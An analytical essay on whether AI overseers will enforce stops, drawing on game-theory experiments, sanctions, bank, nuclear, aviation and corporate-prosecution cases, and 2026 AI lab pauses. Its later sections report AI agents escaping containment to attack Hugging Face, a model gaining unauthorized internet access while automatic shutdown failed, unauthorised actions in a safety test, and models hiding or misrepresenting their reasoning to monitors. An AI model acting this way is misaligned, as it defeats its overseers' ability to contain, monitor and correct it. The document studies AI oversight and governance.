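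Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, ran the chain-store game itself, with one monopolist facing different entrants over eight periods. Weak monopolists, who would have earned more in any single period by sharing the market, often fought all the early entrants, even when the experimenters had created no strong monopolists for them to imitate. Selten's backward induction therefore failed to predict their behavior, as he had expected. Several of Kreps and Wilson's predictions also failed, and according to Schmidt, private beliefs like those in the lending game would not explain the differences.

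The theory does worst at predicting the effect of a change in payoffs. *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building* (Ochs and Neral, 1992) repeated the lending game with six periods and then made defaulting less profitable. In theory, borrowers should have behaved as before and lenders should have lent less, because a borrower who is less tempted to default needs less reward for repaying, but neither happened. Kreps and Wilson's model makes a similarly odd prediction, and it would be unwise to design a penalty around it. Once developers are indifferent between complying and not complying, they comply with probability 1/a, so they comply less often the more the overseer gains from compliance.

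In Camerer and Weigelt's experiments, lenders sometimes lent to a borrower who had already defaulted, which the standard theory rules out. In Schmidt's version of the theory, everyone knows that any action may go wrong by accident, and a good reputation can survive a lapse. An overseer that once failed to enforce a rule may therefore keep some of its credibility, particularly if the failure looked like a mistake.

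A simpler explanation of the results is that people learn from what they see. Camerer, Ho and Chong fitted a model in which lenders only react to experience, while some borrowers realise this and repay to influence what lenders learn. It predicted about 76% of choices in data held back for testing, compared with 72% for a version of the equilibrium theory. The advantage is small, but the equilibrium version also had to assume that lenders believed 91% of the tempted borrowers preferred to repay, a figure the researchers call absurdly high. *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information* (2005) extends the approach to 28 sessions of lending and entry games, where it fits much better than standard equilibrium models.

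In Kreps and Wilson's model, the first 94 developers comply without ever seeing a stop, but developers that learn only from experience would have to see one, perhaps several, before they changed their behaviour. The players in the lending game had dozens of rounds to learn and played for small sums. An AI overseer would be teaching developers by stopping projects, at a large loss to itself each time.

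Richer experiments also give less consistent results. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) describe the design by Jung and colleagues as very stylized and review earlier market experiments on predatory pricing. One experiment found no predatory pricing, even under very favourable conditions. Another found it, but later researchers could reproduce that result only in a simplified setup.

### One fine and many paper mills

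Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward looked for the effect in water pollution by American pulp and paper mills, which mostly answer to state regulators (*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, 2005). In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds. The other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

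If a state has ten mills that each break their limits in 6% of months, and fining one of them cuts the rate to 2% at all ten, nine-tenths of the improvement happens at the other nine mills. An evaluation of the fined mill alone would miss that improvement.

This is better evidence than laboratory experiments provide that companies watch what a regulator does to others. But a state loses very little by fining a mill, and the mill keeps running. The mills learned that their regulator would impose fines, which is only weak evidence that it would close the largest employer in a small town. A fine may also coincide with a wider tightening of enforcement, which would then explain part of the effect. The finding favours moderate penalties that AI overseers can impose repeatedly and in public.

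### The drug regulator's reputation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows what a long-standing reputation for refusing approval can achieve. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer, declined to approve the sedative thalidomide and kept asking its manufacturer for more evidence. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Kelsey became a national hero, and in 1962 Congress strengthened the agency's powers, including by letting it demand proof that a drug works.

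Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that much of the FDA's influence comes from its reputation among companies, doctors, scientists and politicians. Companies design their trials around what they expect the agency to want and abandon weak drugs before applying. The agency therefore shapes many decisions without issuing a refusal.

The FDA meets the conditions for a reputation unusually well. It rules on many drugs every year, companies follow its decisions closely, and it has outlasted generations of officials. It also usually decides before any patient depends on the drug, when a refusal does the agency less harm.

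But a reputation for caution can lead to mistaken stops. If the agency approves a harmful drug, the victims and their families know whom to blame, but if it holds back a good one, some patients die who would have lived, and most of their families never find out. An agency that protects its reputation will therefore tend to reject too many drugs. In the 1970s, critics such as the pharmacologist William Wardell complained of a "drug lag", because useful medicines were reaching American patients years after British ones. An agency can also come under pressure to move faster. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists made the harm done by delay highly visible, and the agency sped up access to experimental treatments.

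The reputation models contain the same danger. Suppose a developer's breach turns out to have an expected harm of 1, while the overseer would lose 20 by stopping the project. If this were the only case, the overseer should let the project continue. But suppose the overseer expects ten more developers, and tolerating this breach would lead each of them to commit one that loses the overseer 5. Stopping the project would then prevent losses of 50, but it would harm this developer and its users in order to deter other companies.

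In the models, a firm overseer stops every breach, so developers see any exception as weakness. If they instead expected a firm overseer to stop every project that fails a published test, the overseer could let a safe project continue and keep its reputation, as long as someone else ran the test.

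## Evidence from banks, nuclear plants, aircraft and sanctions

When a threat works, no stop occurs, so a list of past stops overrepresents threats that failed. Anyone who judged stop authority from such a list would probably underestimate it. Researchers who study economic sanctions have tried to correct this selection bias by counting threats as well as imposed sanctions.

### Sanctions that nobody had to impose

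A government that cuts trade with another country to change its policy also hurts its own exporters. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) cites an estimate that this costs the United States $18 billion a year. Most scholars thought sanctions worked poorly. In the standard data set, they succeeded 34% of the time between 1900 and 1990, and one critic who rechecked the cases lowered that figure to 5%. But only five of the 116 episodes in the data set ended with a threat alone. Both sides lose when sanctions begin, so a target that is going to give in has good reason to do so before then. Sanctions are therefore imposed mostly on targets that would rather suffer them than give in.

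Drezner tested this on 195 American threats over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental protection. US law in these areas requires officials to threaten sanctions through a formal procedure, so threats are recorded even when they work. The target made significant concessions in 66.7% of the episodes that ended with the threat, compared with 41.7% of those in which the United States went on to impose sanctions.

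| Subject of the dispute | Threats | Target gave in before sanctions | Target held out and the US did not impose sanctions | US imposed sanctions | Target gave in after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 86 | 40 | 31 | 15 | 5 |
| Labour standards | 33 | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Environment | 76 | 35 | 3 | 38 | 20 |
| All | 195 | 90 | 45 | 60 | 25 |

The 66.7% is easy to misread because it counts only episodes that ended at the threat stage. In these, either the target gave in or the United States let the matter drop. If the United States had imposed sanctions on every target that held out, the rate would have been 100%, even if no more targets had given in. The 92% rate in environmental disputes is high mostly because the United States let off only three targets that held out. But in each of the three areas, targets gave in early to 45 to 47% of all threats.

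The table also shows roughly how often the United States carried out its threat when the target did not give in. It imposed sanctions on 93% of the targets that held out in environmental disputes, but on only 33% in trade disputes and 39% in labour disputes. These figures are rough because some targets made token concessions that may have satisfied officials. Backward induction predicts that the environmental threats would bring more early concessions than the others, but they did not. Perhaps the targets didn't know how serious the United States was. Many changed course within days of the sanctions starting, once they saw that the threat was real. The environmental demands may also have been harder to meet.

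A much larger dataset gives the selection argument weaker support. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes 1,412 cases, of which 567 involved only threats. If negotiated settlements count as successes and unknown outcomes as failures, 262 of the threat-only cases succeeded (about 46%), as did 314 of the cases where the sender imposed sanctions (about 37%). Only 45% of the successes therefore came before any sanctions, compared with 78% in Drezner's data. Part of the difference may arise because the larger dataset includes senders that imposed sanctions without threatening them first.

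Counting threats still leaves some of the selection problem. A US law that promises sanctions against any country that sponsors terrorism is, in a sense, a standing threat to every country. Morgan and colleagues count it as a threat only against countries that break its conditions, because including every country that never considered sponsoring terrorism would make threats look far too effective. A licensing law raises the same problem.

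The sanctions data are also relevant to the problem of stopping while a rival continues. Joint sanctions by several countries won at least partial concessions in 51% of the cases with a known outcome, compared with 31% for countries acting alone. However, countries may be more willing to join when the target already looks likely to give in.

### Closing a bank before an election

A failing bank's accounts show roughly when the government ought to step in, so researchers can detect a delay even if nobody made a threat.

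Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç followed the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging-market countries from 1994 to 2000. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks, and Brown and Dinç reported in 2005 that governments were less likely to do so before elections. In *Too Many to Fail?* (2011), a later article on the same banks, their main estimates were that intervention was 3.3 to 5.0 percentage points less likely in the second half of the electoral cycle than in the first. That is a big effect, because governments intervened in only about 5% of the banks in an average year.

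The 2011 article's main finding is that a government was 15 to 40% more likely to act against a failing bank when the rest of the country's banking system was fairly healthy (at the 75th percentile) than when it was fairly weak (at the 25th), as Acharya and Yorulmazer's theory predicts. The effect was stronger for large banks and for governments with large budget deficits, which suggests that governments held back partly because of the immediate expense of a rescue.

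A government might also have a legitimate reason to delay closing a bank, such as fear that the closure would bring down other banks. If that fear explained the delays, governments should have waited longest to close banks that had borrowed heavily from other banks. Brown and Dinç found no clear sign of this, but the annual accounts they used could easily miss loans between banks, which are often made overnight. They also found that banking crises, the state of the economy and the size of the bank did not explain the effect. They could not observe less visible kinds of help, such as emergency loans.

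The electoral effect is not confined to countries with weak institutions. Liu and Ngo (2014) found in *Elections, political competition and bank failure* that US banks were about 45% less likely to fail in the year before an election for state governor. States hold these elections in different years, so a national boom or slump can't easily explain the result. The effect came entirely from states where the governor's party also controlled both houses of the legislature. Close elections, where a politician has most to lose from a bank failure, made no significant difference. So politicians' ability to interfere seems to have mattered more than how strong their motive was.

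AmTrust, a savings bank in Cleveland, is an example of how the interference can work. Regulators issued an order against it in November 2008, and it then missed a 31 December deadline to raise capital. When the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) tried to seize the bank in January, a local congressman and the city's mayor persuaded the Treasury and the White House to stop the seizure. The FDIC took the bank 11 months later. By then its common equity had fallen by $667 million in a year, and the failure cost the insurance fund $2 billion. Prompt corrective action, the automatic triggers Congress had enacted to prevent such delays, was in force throughout.

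The best evidence that elections themselves reduce bank failures, rather than something else that coincides with them, comes from *Independent Regulators and Financial Stability* (Del Angel and Richardson, 2022). It studies an early twentieth-century reform that put previously independent bank regulators under state governors. Afterwards, failures fell during governors' campaigns among the banks those governors supervised, but not among nationally chartered banks. Campaigns for other offices had no such effect. This supports delegating the decision to someone the politician can't easily overrule.

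When governments acted, they rarely shut the bank. In 34 of the 40 cases in emerging markets, they took it over and kept it running. The owners lost control, but because depositors kept their accounts, a takeover was much easier for a government to accept than a closure.

### The shutdown order for Davis-Besse

In August 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was worried about cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. It asked the operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect the tubes by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required shutting down the reactor. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when the plant would shut down to refuel anyway.

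In an internal memo, NRC staff said that FirstEnergy had not given enough information to justify the delay. They dropped a similar order they had proposed for another plant, Cook 2. The head of the agency's staff then sent the commissioners an order that would require Davis-Besse to shut down by 31 December. The covering memo, *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01* (Travers), said that the staff intended to issue the order after at least five working days.

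They never did. On 29 November, the director of reactor regulation accepted a shutdown date of 16 February, with some extra precautions. This gave FirstEnergy 47 days beyond the deadline, about half of the 90 it had asked for.

On 7 March 2002, with the plant shut down, the company found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. Acid from the leaking tubes had eaten through six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst, the reactor would probably have melted down unless the backup safety systems worked, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). The plant did not restart until March 2004.

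The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had held back largely because it wanted to spare FirstEnergy the expense of an early shutdown, and that its staff had come to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. The NRC sells no electricity, but one of its performance goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry, so part of the company's loss was also a loss for the agency.

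The commissioners rejected this account. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), the agency's chairman called the criticism "Monday-morning quarterbacking" and said the agency's experts had unanimously agreed that the extra weeks raised no significant safety concern. The cracks turned out to be of the type and size the experts had predicted, and nobody at the agency had known about the hole.

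GAO found that the agency's own risk estimate, although too low, already exceeded the levels the agency generally accepted. The complaint about hindsight is fair, but it doesn't answer this finding. The agency also had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant, so its staff used the rules for amending a licence. The corrosion had probably been going on for years, and a shutdown at the end of December would have revealed it only about seven weeks earlier. The more serious failure was that inspectors had seen clogged air monitors and acid deposits on the lid without recognising what they meant.

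It is still unclear whether the order was a bluff. The director of reactor regulation told the inspector general that he had never intended to issue it, because he thought he lacked a legal basis. Meserve replied that no senior colleague remembered the director saying so, and had no doubt that the agency would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified its delay. The company couldn't know whether the NRC would issue the order, and it gave up about half of what it wanted. The NRC had shut a plant before. In 1987 it closed Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators were sleeping on duty, though that was much easier to prove than cracks that nobody had yet inspected.

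### Who grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, and when

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. Another MAX had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. Aviation authorities then had to decide, on nearly the same evidence, whether to ground the aircraft:

| Authority | Date of grounding | What it had at stake |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March | Its airlines flew about a quarter of the aircraft in service, and a state company was developing a competitor |
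| Indonesia | 11 March | The first crash had happened there, and its airlines flew few of the aircraft |
| Britain and the European Union | 12 March | European airlines had some of the aircraft, and Europe is the home of Boeing's main rival, Airbus |
| Canada | 13 March | Its airlines had about 40, and it had accepted the American certification |
| United States | 13 March | Its airlines had about 70, Boeing was a leading exporter, and its own agency had certified the aircraft |

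The day before it grounded the aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it saw no basis for doing so. It was the last major authority to ground them. This fits the idea that an overseer with more to lose waits longer, if the loss includes damage to a national manufacturer and to the overseer's own reputation. The number of aircraft each country had to ground is a poor predictor of the order in which countries acted. China had the most and was among the first, though it was also in a trade dispute with the United States at the time.

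The FAA, however, said it had been waiting for evidence linking the two crashes, which arrived on 13 March as satellite data and findings from the crash site. Canada had much less at stake in Boeing, yet it waited for the same kind of evidence and acted on the same day. The whole sequence took three days, which is too short to separate caution about evidence from reluctance to stop. The groundings abroad also changed the American decision. Because the aircraft could no longer fly to much of the world, a grounding at home would disrupt fewer flights, and a further crash would have been harder to excuse.

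The FAA's response to the first crash is more revealing. An internal analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the plane fly while Boeing rewrote the software, wrongly judging the risk tolerable for the months this would take. The eventual grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. No threat was involved, so the case tests only the agency's willingness to stop.

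The FAA moved much faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the next day the agency grounded the 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel. They began returning to service about three weeks later, after inspections. The FAA also limited Boeing's production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month, and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

Besides the smaller number of aircraft, the FAA had other reasons to act quickly, since it had been heavily criticised for how it acted in 2019 and the hole in the fuselage was obvious. The production cap lasted far longer than the grounding and resembles the ban on signing up new hospitals in the earlier example. Airlines kept the aircraft they already had, so the main loss fell on Boeing and on customers waiting for deliveries. The FAA could therefore keep the cap in place until it was satisfied with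 the factory.

### From Arthur Andersen to Boeing

A criminal charge can work like the revocation of a licence. In March 2002 the US Department of Justice carried out its threat to indict Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, for destroying documents about its client Enron. The firm had refused to plead guilty because a conviction would end its right to audit public companies. Clients left within weeks, a jury convicted the firm in June, and by September the firm, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, had stopped auditing public companies. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then little of the firm remained.

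For the government, the loss included the jobs and a market with four big auditors instead of five. Prosecutors then made much more use of deferred prosecution, an existing arrangement in which they file a charge and drop it after a few years if the company pays, reforms and stays out of trouble. KPMG, another big accounting firm, got such an agreement in 2005 over illegal tax shelters and paid $456 million. Destroying KPMG might have left only three big auditors. The bank HSBC got an agreement in 2012 over money laundering. A few months later the attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that the size of some institutions made them difficult to prosecute.

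Fear of another Andersen is probably not the only reason for the change. An agreement brings money and reforms sooner than a trial, with less risk of losing. Andersen may also have been a poor guide to what a conviction does, since Enron's collapse had already ruined the firm's reputation and exposed it to enormous lawsuits. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff looked at publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that the conviction had destroyed. But prosecutors may have charged only companies they expected to survive, which would be selection bias again. In 2014 the banks Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty and stayed open. Prosecutors had reduced the damage the convictions would do by first discussing the consequences with the regulators that controlled the banks' licences.

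A deferred prosecution carries its own threat, because the company faces trial if it breaks the terms. In January 2021 Boeing accepted a $2.5 billion agreement of this kind over a charge that it had deceived the FAA about the MAX. In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 the department, now under a new administration, settled for a further $1.1 billion agreement without a conviction, and the judge dismissed the case that November.

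After Boeing broke its agreement, the Justice Department began to carry out its threat to prosecute and then withdrew. The department had a good deal to lose from a conviction, because Boeing builds military aircraft and a conviction could have complicated its government contracts. The change of administration and the uncertainty of a trial would also explain the withdrawal. Whatever the reason, other companies with deferred prosecution agreements have now seen that breaking one need not lead to a conviction.

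### The threat to take over Thames Water

Thames Water supplies water or sewerage to about 16 million people in and around London and owes well over £15 billion. If it can't pay its debts or seriously fails in its duties, the government or the regulator, Ofwat, can ask a court to put it into special administration. An administrator would then run the company and keep its services running, much as most governments in Brown and Dinç's sample kept failed banks open.

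Shareholders refused to invest more in 2024, and the investment firm KKR withdrew from a rescue in June 2025. Ministers said they were ready to use special administration and hired advisers to prepare for it. Ofwat fined the company a record £122.7 million, then let it postpone most of the payment. The company's main lenders offered new money and a partial write-off of its debt, but asked for leniency over future pollution penalties. The talks were still going on at the end of 2025, and the government had not applied to the court.

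Special administration would require the state to lend the administrator several billion pounds, according to press reports, and ministers feared it would raise other utilities' borrowing costs. The lenders knew this, so the threat put pressure on the government as well as on them. In the Nash bargaining model, a threat that hurts both sides about equally gains the overseer nothing, which roughly fits how the talks went. Waiting may also have been sensible, because a private rescue would spare taxpayers the expense, and the government lost little by delaying special administration while a rescue was still possible. The government is willing to use such powers in some cases, as when it put the energy supplier Bulb into a similar regime in 2021.

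### Comparing the cases with AI

| Case | Overseer's main loss from acting | Was a threat called? | What the overseer did | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sanctions | Lost trade | In 105 of 195 episodes | Imposed sanctions in 60 of the 105 | Token concessions may have satisfied officials |
| Failing banks | Votes and rescue money | Often no explicit threat | Delayed, then usually took the bank over | Fear of spreading the failure |
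| Davis-Besse, 2001 | Burden on industry, risk of a weak legal case | Partly | Accepted a later date | Experts thought the delay was safe |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Harm to Boeing, airlines and its own reputation | No prior threat | Grounded it after most others had | Waiting for evidence |
| 737 MAX 9, 2024 | Some cancelled flights, slower deliveries | No prior threat | Grounded one variant, capped production | Criticism of its conduct in 2019 |
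| Arthur Andersen, 2002 | Jobs and a major auditor | Yes | Indicted the firm | Enron had already ruined it |
| Boeing prosecution, 2024–25 | Trouble for a defence supplier | Yes | Sought a conviction, then settled | New administration, uncertain trial |
| Thames Water, to the end of 2025 | Public money, dearer borrowing | Partly | Prepared but did not apply | A private rescue was still possible |

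The bank studies deserve the most weight because they cover many decisions and compare banks in similar trouble at different times. The single cases are famous largely because something went wrong. A case in which a reactor's owner inspected it on time after a letter from the regulator rarely gets a long report. The single cases are therefore useful for showing how the drawbacks of stopping affect a decision, but they can't show how often this happens.

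Like the NRC in November 2001, an AI overseer would often have a forecast of danger but no visible damage. If anything, the overseer would be in a worse position, because engineers understand how steel cracks much better than anyone understands how an AI model might fail. A demand for proof could then delay a stop even when nobody at the agency intends to favour the developer. GAO proposed written guidance on when to shut down, which would take few resources and doesn't depend on settling who was right about Davis-Besse.

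Keeping a service running under new management would work for only some AI projects. If the developer of an AI model used by hospitals went bankrupt or lied to its regulator, a government could appoint an administrator to run the model, provided it could hire the engineers and keep access to the chips. If the model itself were dangerous, the overseer would have to switch it off, as the FAA had to ground the 737 MAX, and the hospitals would need a replacement.

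An overseer would probably be less reluctant to order a short pause than these cases suggest. Andersen could not recover, and the MAX took 20 months to return to service, while a developer can restore a paused model in hours. The cases are a better guide to revoking a licence when that would drive customers away for good. None of them is much like halting a training run. The closest is the cap on Boeing's production, which the FAA kept in place for years and which did not disrupt existing flights, but the FAA was not worried that a rival country would overtake the United States in the meantime.

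## AI companies that stopped their own work

OpenAI halted training runs twice in 2026 and Anthropic did so once. Anthropic later postponed the start of another run. In all four cases the company was its own overseer, so nobody defied it. An earlier dispute at OpenAI did involve open defiance, but the board was trying to replace the chief executive and had not ordered any project to stop.

### Five days at OpenAI in November 2023

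On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. A charity controlled the company through this board, and the board's independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job, but it gave no examples. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his position as chairman of the board and resigned the same day.

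Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the directors to take Altman back. The directors refused and appointed a new interim chief executive, the second in three days. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. About 500 of the roughly 770 employees had signed by the morning, and the number soon passed 700. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted as a director to remove Altman and now said he regretted it. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Only one of the four directors who had voted to remove him stayed on.

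The employees' threat to leave was easy to believe. People who leave a young company usually give up shares they can't yet sell, but these shares would have been worth little if most of the staff had gone, so each new signature made leaving less of a sacrifice for the next person. Altman's removal had also put in doubt a deal, valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, in which employees had hoped to sell some of their shares. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone.

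The directors owned no shares, so the loss they faced was damage to the charity's mission. If they held out, the same people would do the same work at Microsoft, where the board had no authority. Most of the danger would remain, as it would for a government that stopped its own developer while a rival continued. The letter also claimed that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A director could sincerely believe that and still give in, because Microsoft's offer meant that the work would continue even if the company was destroyed.

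People who were involved disagree about why the removal failed. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board, which published a summary in March 2024. The firm found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or advance notice to important stakeholders, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever later testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

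Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave a different account in 2024, saying that Altman had withheld information for years and had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She thought the directors had to act secretly because Altman would have undermined them if he had known. She also thought many employees had backed him because they believed the company would otherwise collapse, and that some feared retaliation. She and Tasha McCauley, another former director, concluded in *The Economist* that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

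These accounts are partly compatible. The directors had few defenders partly because they gave no public explanation, and they lost without that support partly because the staff could take jobs at Microsoft. If the directors had published their evidence on the first day, they might have kept more of the staff, though they would have needed to keep hundreds more. Neither source is neutral, since the summary of the WilmerHale review comes from the board that replaced the directors, and Toner was defending her own decision.

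The harm to an overseer from using a power can therefore grow sharply afterward if the people affected can move elsewhere. The directors had a clear legal right to remove Altman, but keeping him out depended on the cooperation of people who could leave. This doesn't show that employees would resist a pause over a specific danger, and by 2026 many of them were asking for slower development.

### OpenAI's first training pause

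On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing had left their permitted environment and were attacking Hugging Face. It shut the agents down and stopped using its most advanced models in any research work that could run code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

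The attack was one of two reasons OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave for slowing down. The other was early evidence that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Altman gave a third reason in an interview quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz. He said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably behave as intended.

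When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, the two weeks were over, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold because the company wanted more evidence from smaller runs first. Many research tasks involving Astra were also waiting for more secure systems. Customers kept everything they already had, and OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* said that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

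OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays". Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing used to investigate the attack at $4 million to $15 million, which is tiny for a company preparing to sell shares at a reported valuation of a trillion dollars. The new monitoring will probably cost more. OpenAI estimated it would add roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it monitors, or $200 million for every $1 billion. Because OpenAI has to keep paying for it after the pause, meeting the conditions for restarting may cost more than the two lost weeks.

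In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than three weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, traces the pause to two incidents reported in late July, including one in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Given its length, the pause had probably begun by the time of the mid-August statement or soon after. The two statements may still be consistent, but outsiders, including OpenAI's board, could easily have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down alone.

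### The second pause and the failed shutdown

On 20 September an OpenAI research model again gained unauthorized internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Under the rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The company evidently had the authority to stop this run, and there is no sign that it was unwilling, but it lacked a working shutdown mechanism.

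OpenAI announced its second pause on 25 September, which covered training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. The company promised to resume only after confirming that the fault was fixed and carrying out more simulated attacks on its own systems. It also abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned to start again with better alignment methods, so it lost the work done in that run as well as time.

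OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, published three weeks later. The halt had lasted six to eleven days, depending on how soon after the incident it began. OpenAI itself decided when it had met its conditions. On 22 October, METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. A determined search of any large system will find some, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too early. But an outside evaluator with the power to approve the restart might well have waited for the results.

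Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the new escape suggests the August improvements were insufficient. They did help, because the monitoring caught this incident within minutes. The company ended the first pause when it had fixed the problems it knew about and believed its controls were good enough, but the next incident exposed a gap it had missed. A pause that ends on the developer's own judgement can therefore easily be too short, even if the developer is sincere.

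The second pause is also good evidence that OpenAI is willing to stop. The company had already suffered the setback of one stop and could have blamed a single faulty setting, but it halted a wider range of work than before. It also said publicly that it would probably have to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

It is unclear how freely OpenAI chose to pause. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, and the Senate was already investigating the July attack. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. No official had ordered a stop, but the company may have expected worse treatment if it carried on. If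 so, the pause was partly a response to an unstated threat.

### Anthropic's restricted model and delayed run

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of a model without stopping any training. Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at exploiting flaws in software, so the company gave it only to selected organisations to secure their own systems. A safer version followed in June, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes an Anthropic executive calling that release "deliberately more conservative".

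Restricting a release costs the developer some sales, but it can still use the model in its own research, including research on the next model. The restriction helps keep a dangerous tool away from criminals, but it doesn't limit what a model might do during the developer's own tests, where the July attack began. It may also be good publicity, because calling a model too powerful to sell suggests that it is very capable. Epoch AI, a research group, later found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

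Anthropic then postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei disclosed on 30 November that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy). Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. He called a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

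Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in recent months. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company limited its own use of one new model while it did more testing. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

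This case is more interesting than the summer pauses because no incident triggered it. After an attack on another company, the probability of further harm is obviously high, and much of that harm would fall on the developer through lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Anthropic acted on a forecast, which the American nuclear regulator failed to do at Davis-Besse. But Anthropic had been through its own incidents in July, so its decision was not entirely detached from events.

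### What employees said about unreleased models

Six days before Amodei's essay, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests, and that some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought this was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

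OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed pretraining a model for security reasons. It also rejected a proposal to keep the strongest models for internal use. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," its spokesperson said, and the summer's incidents support that claim.

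Two dozen anonymous sources don't show what most of the staff think, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Still, they know more than outsiders do about the models and about the executives who would have to stop them. Their doubts are about willingness to stop as well as about the technology. In 2023 OpenAI's employees defeated their own board by threatening to leave, and a similar threat could in principle force a company to stop. The 1,100 signatories of the open letter made no such threat and asked for government help instead. Both companies endorsed the letter within hours, which would have been harder if the signatories had told them to halt a particular run.

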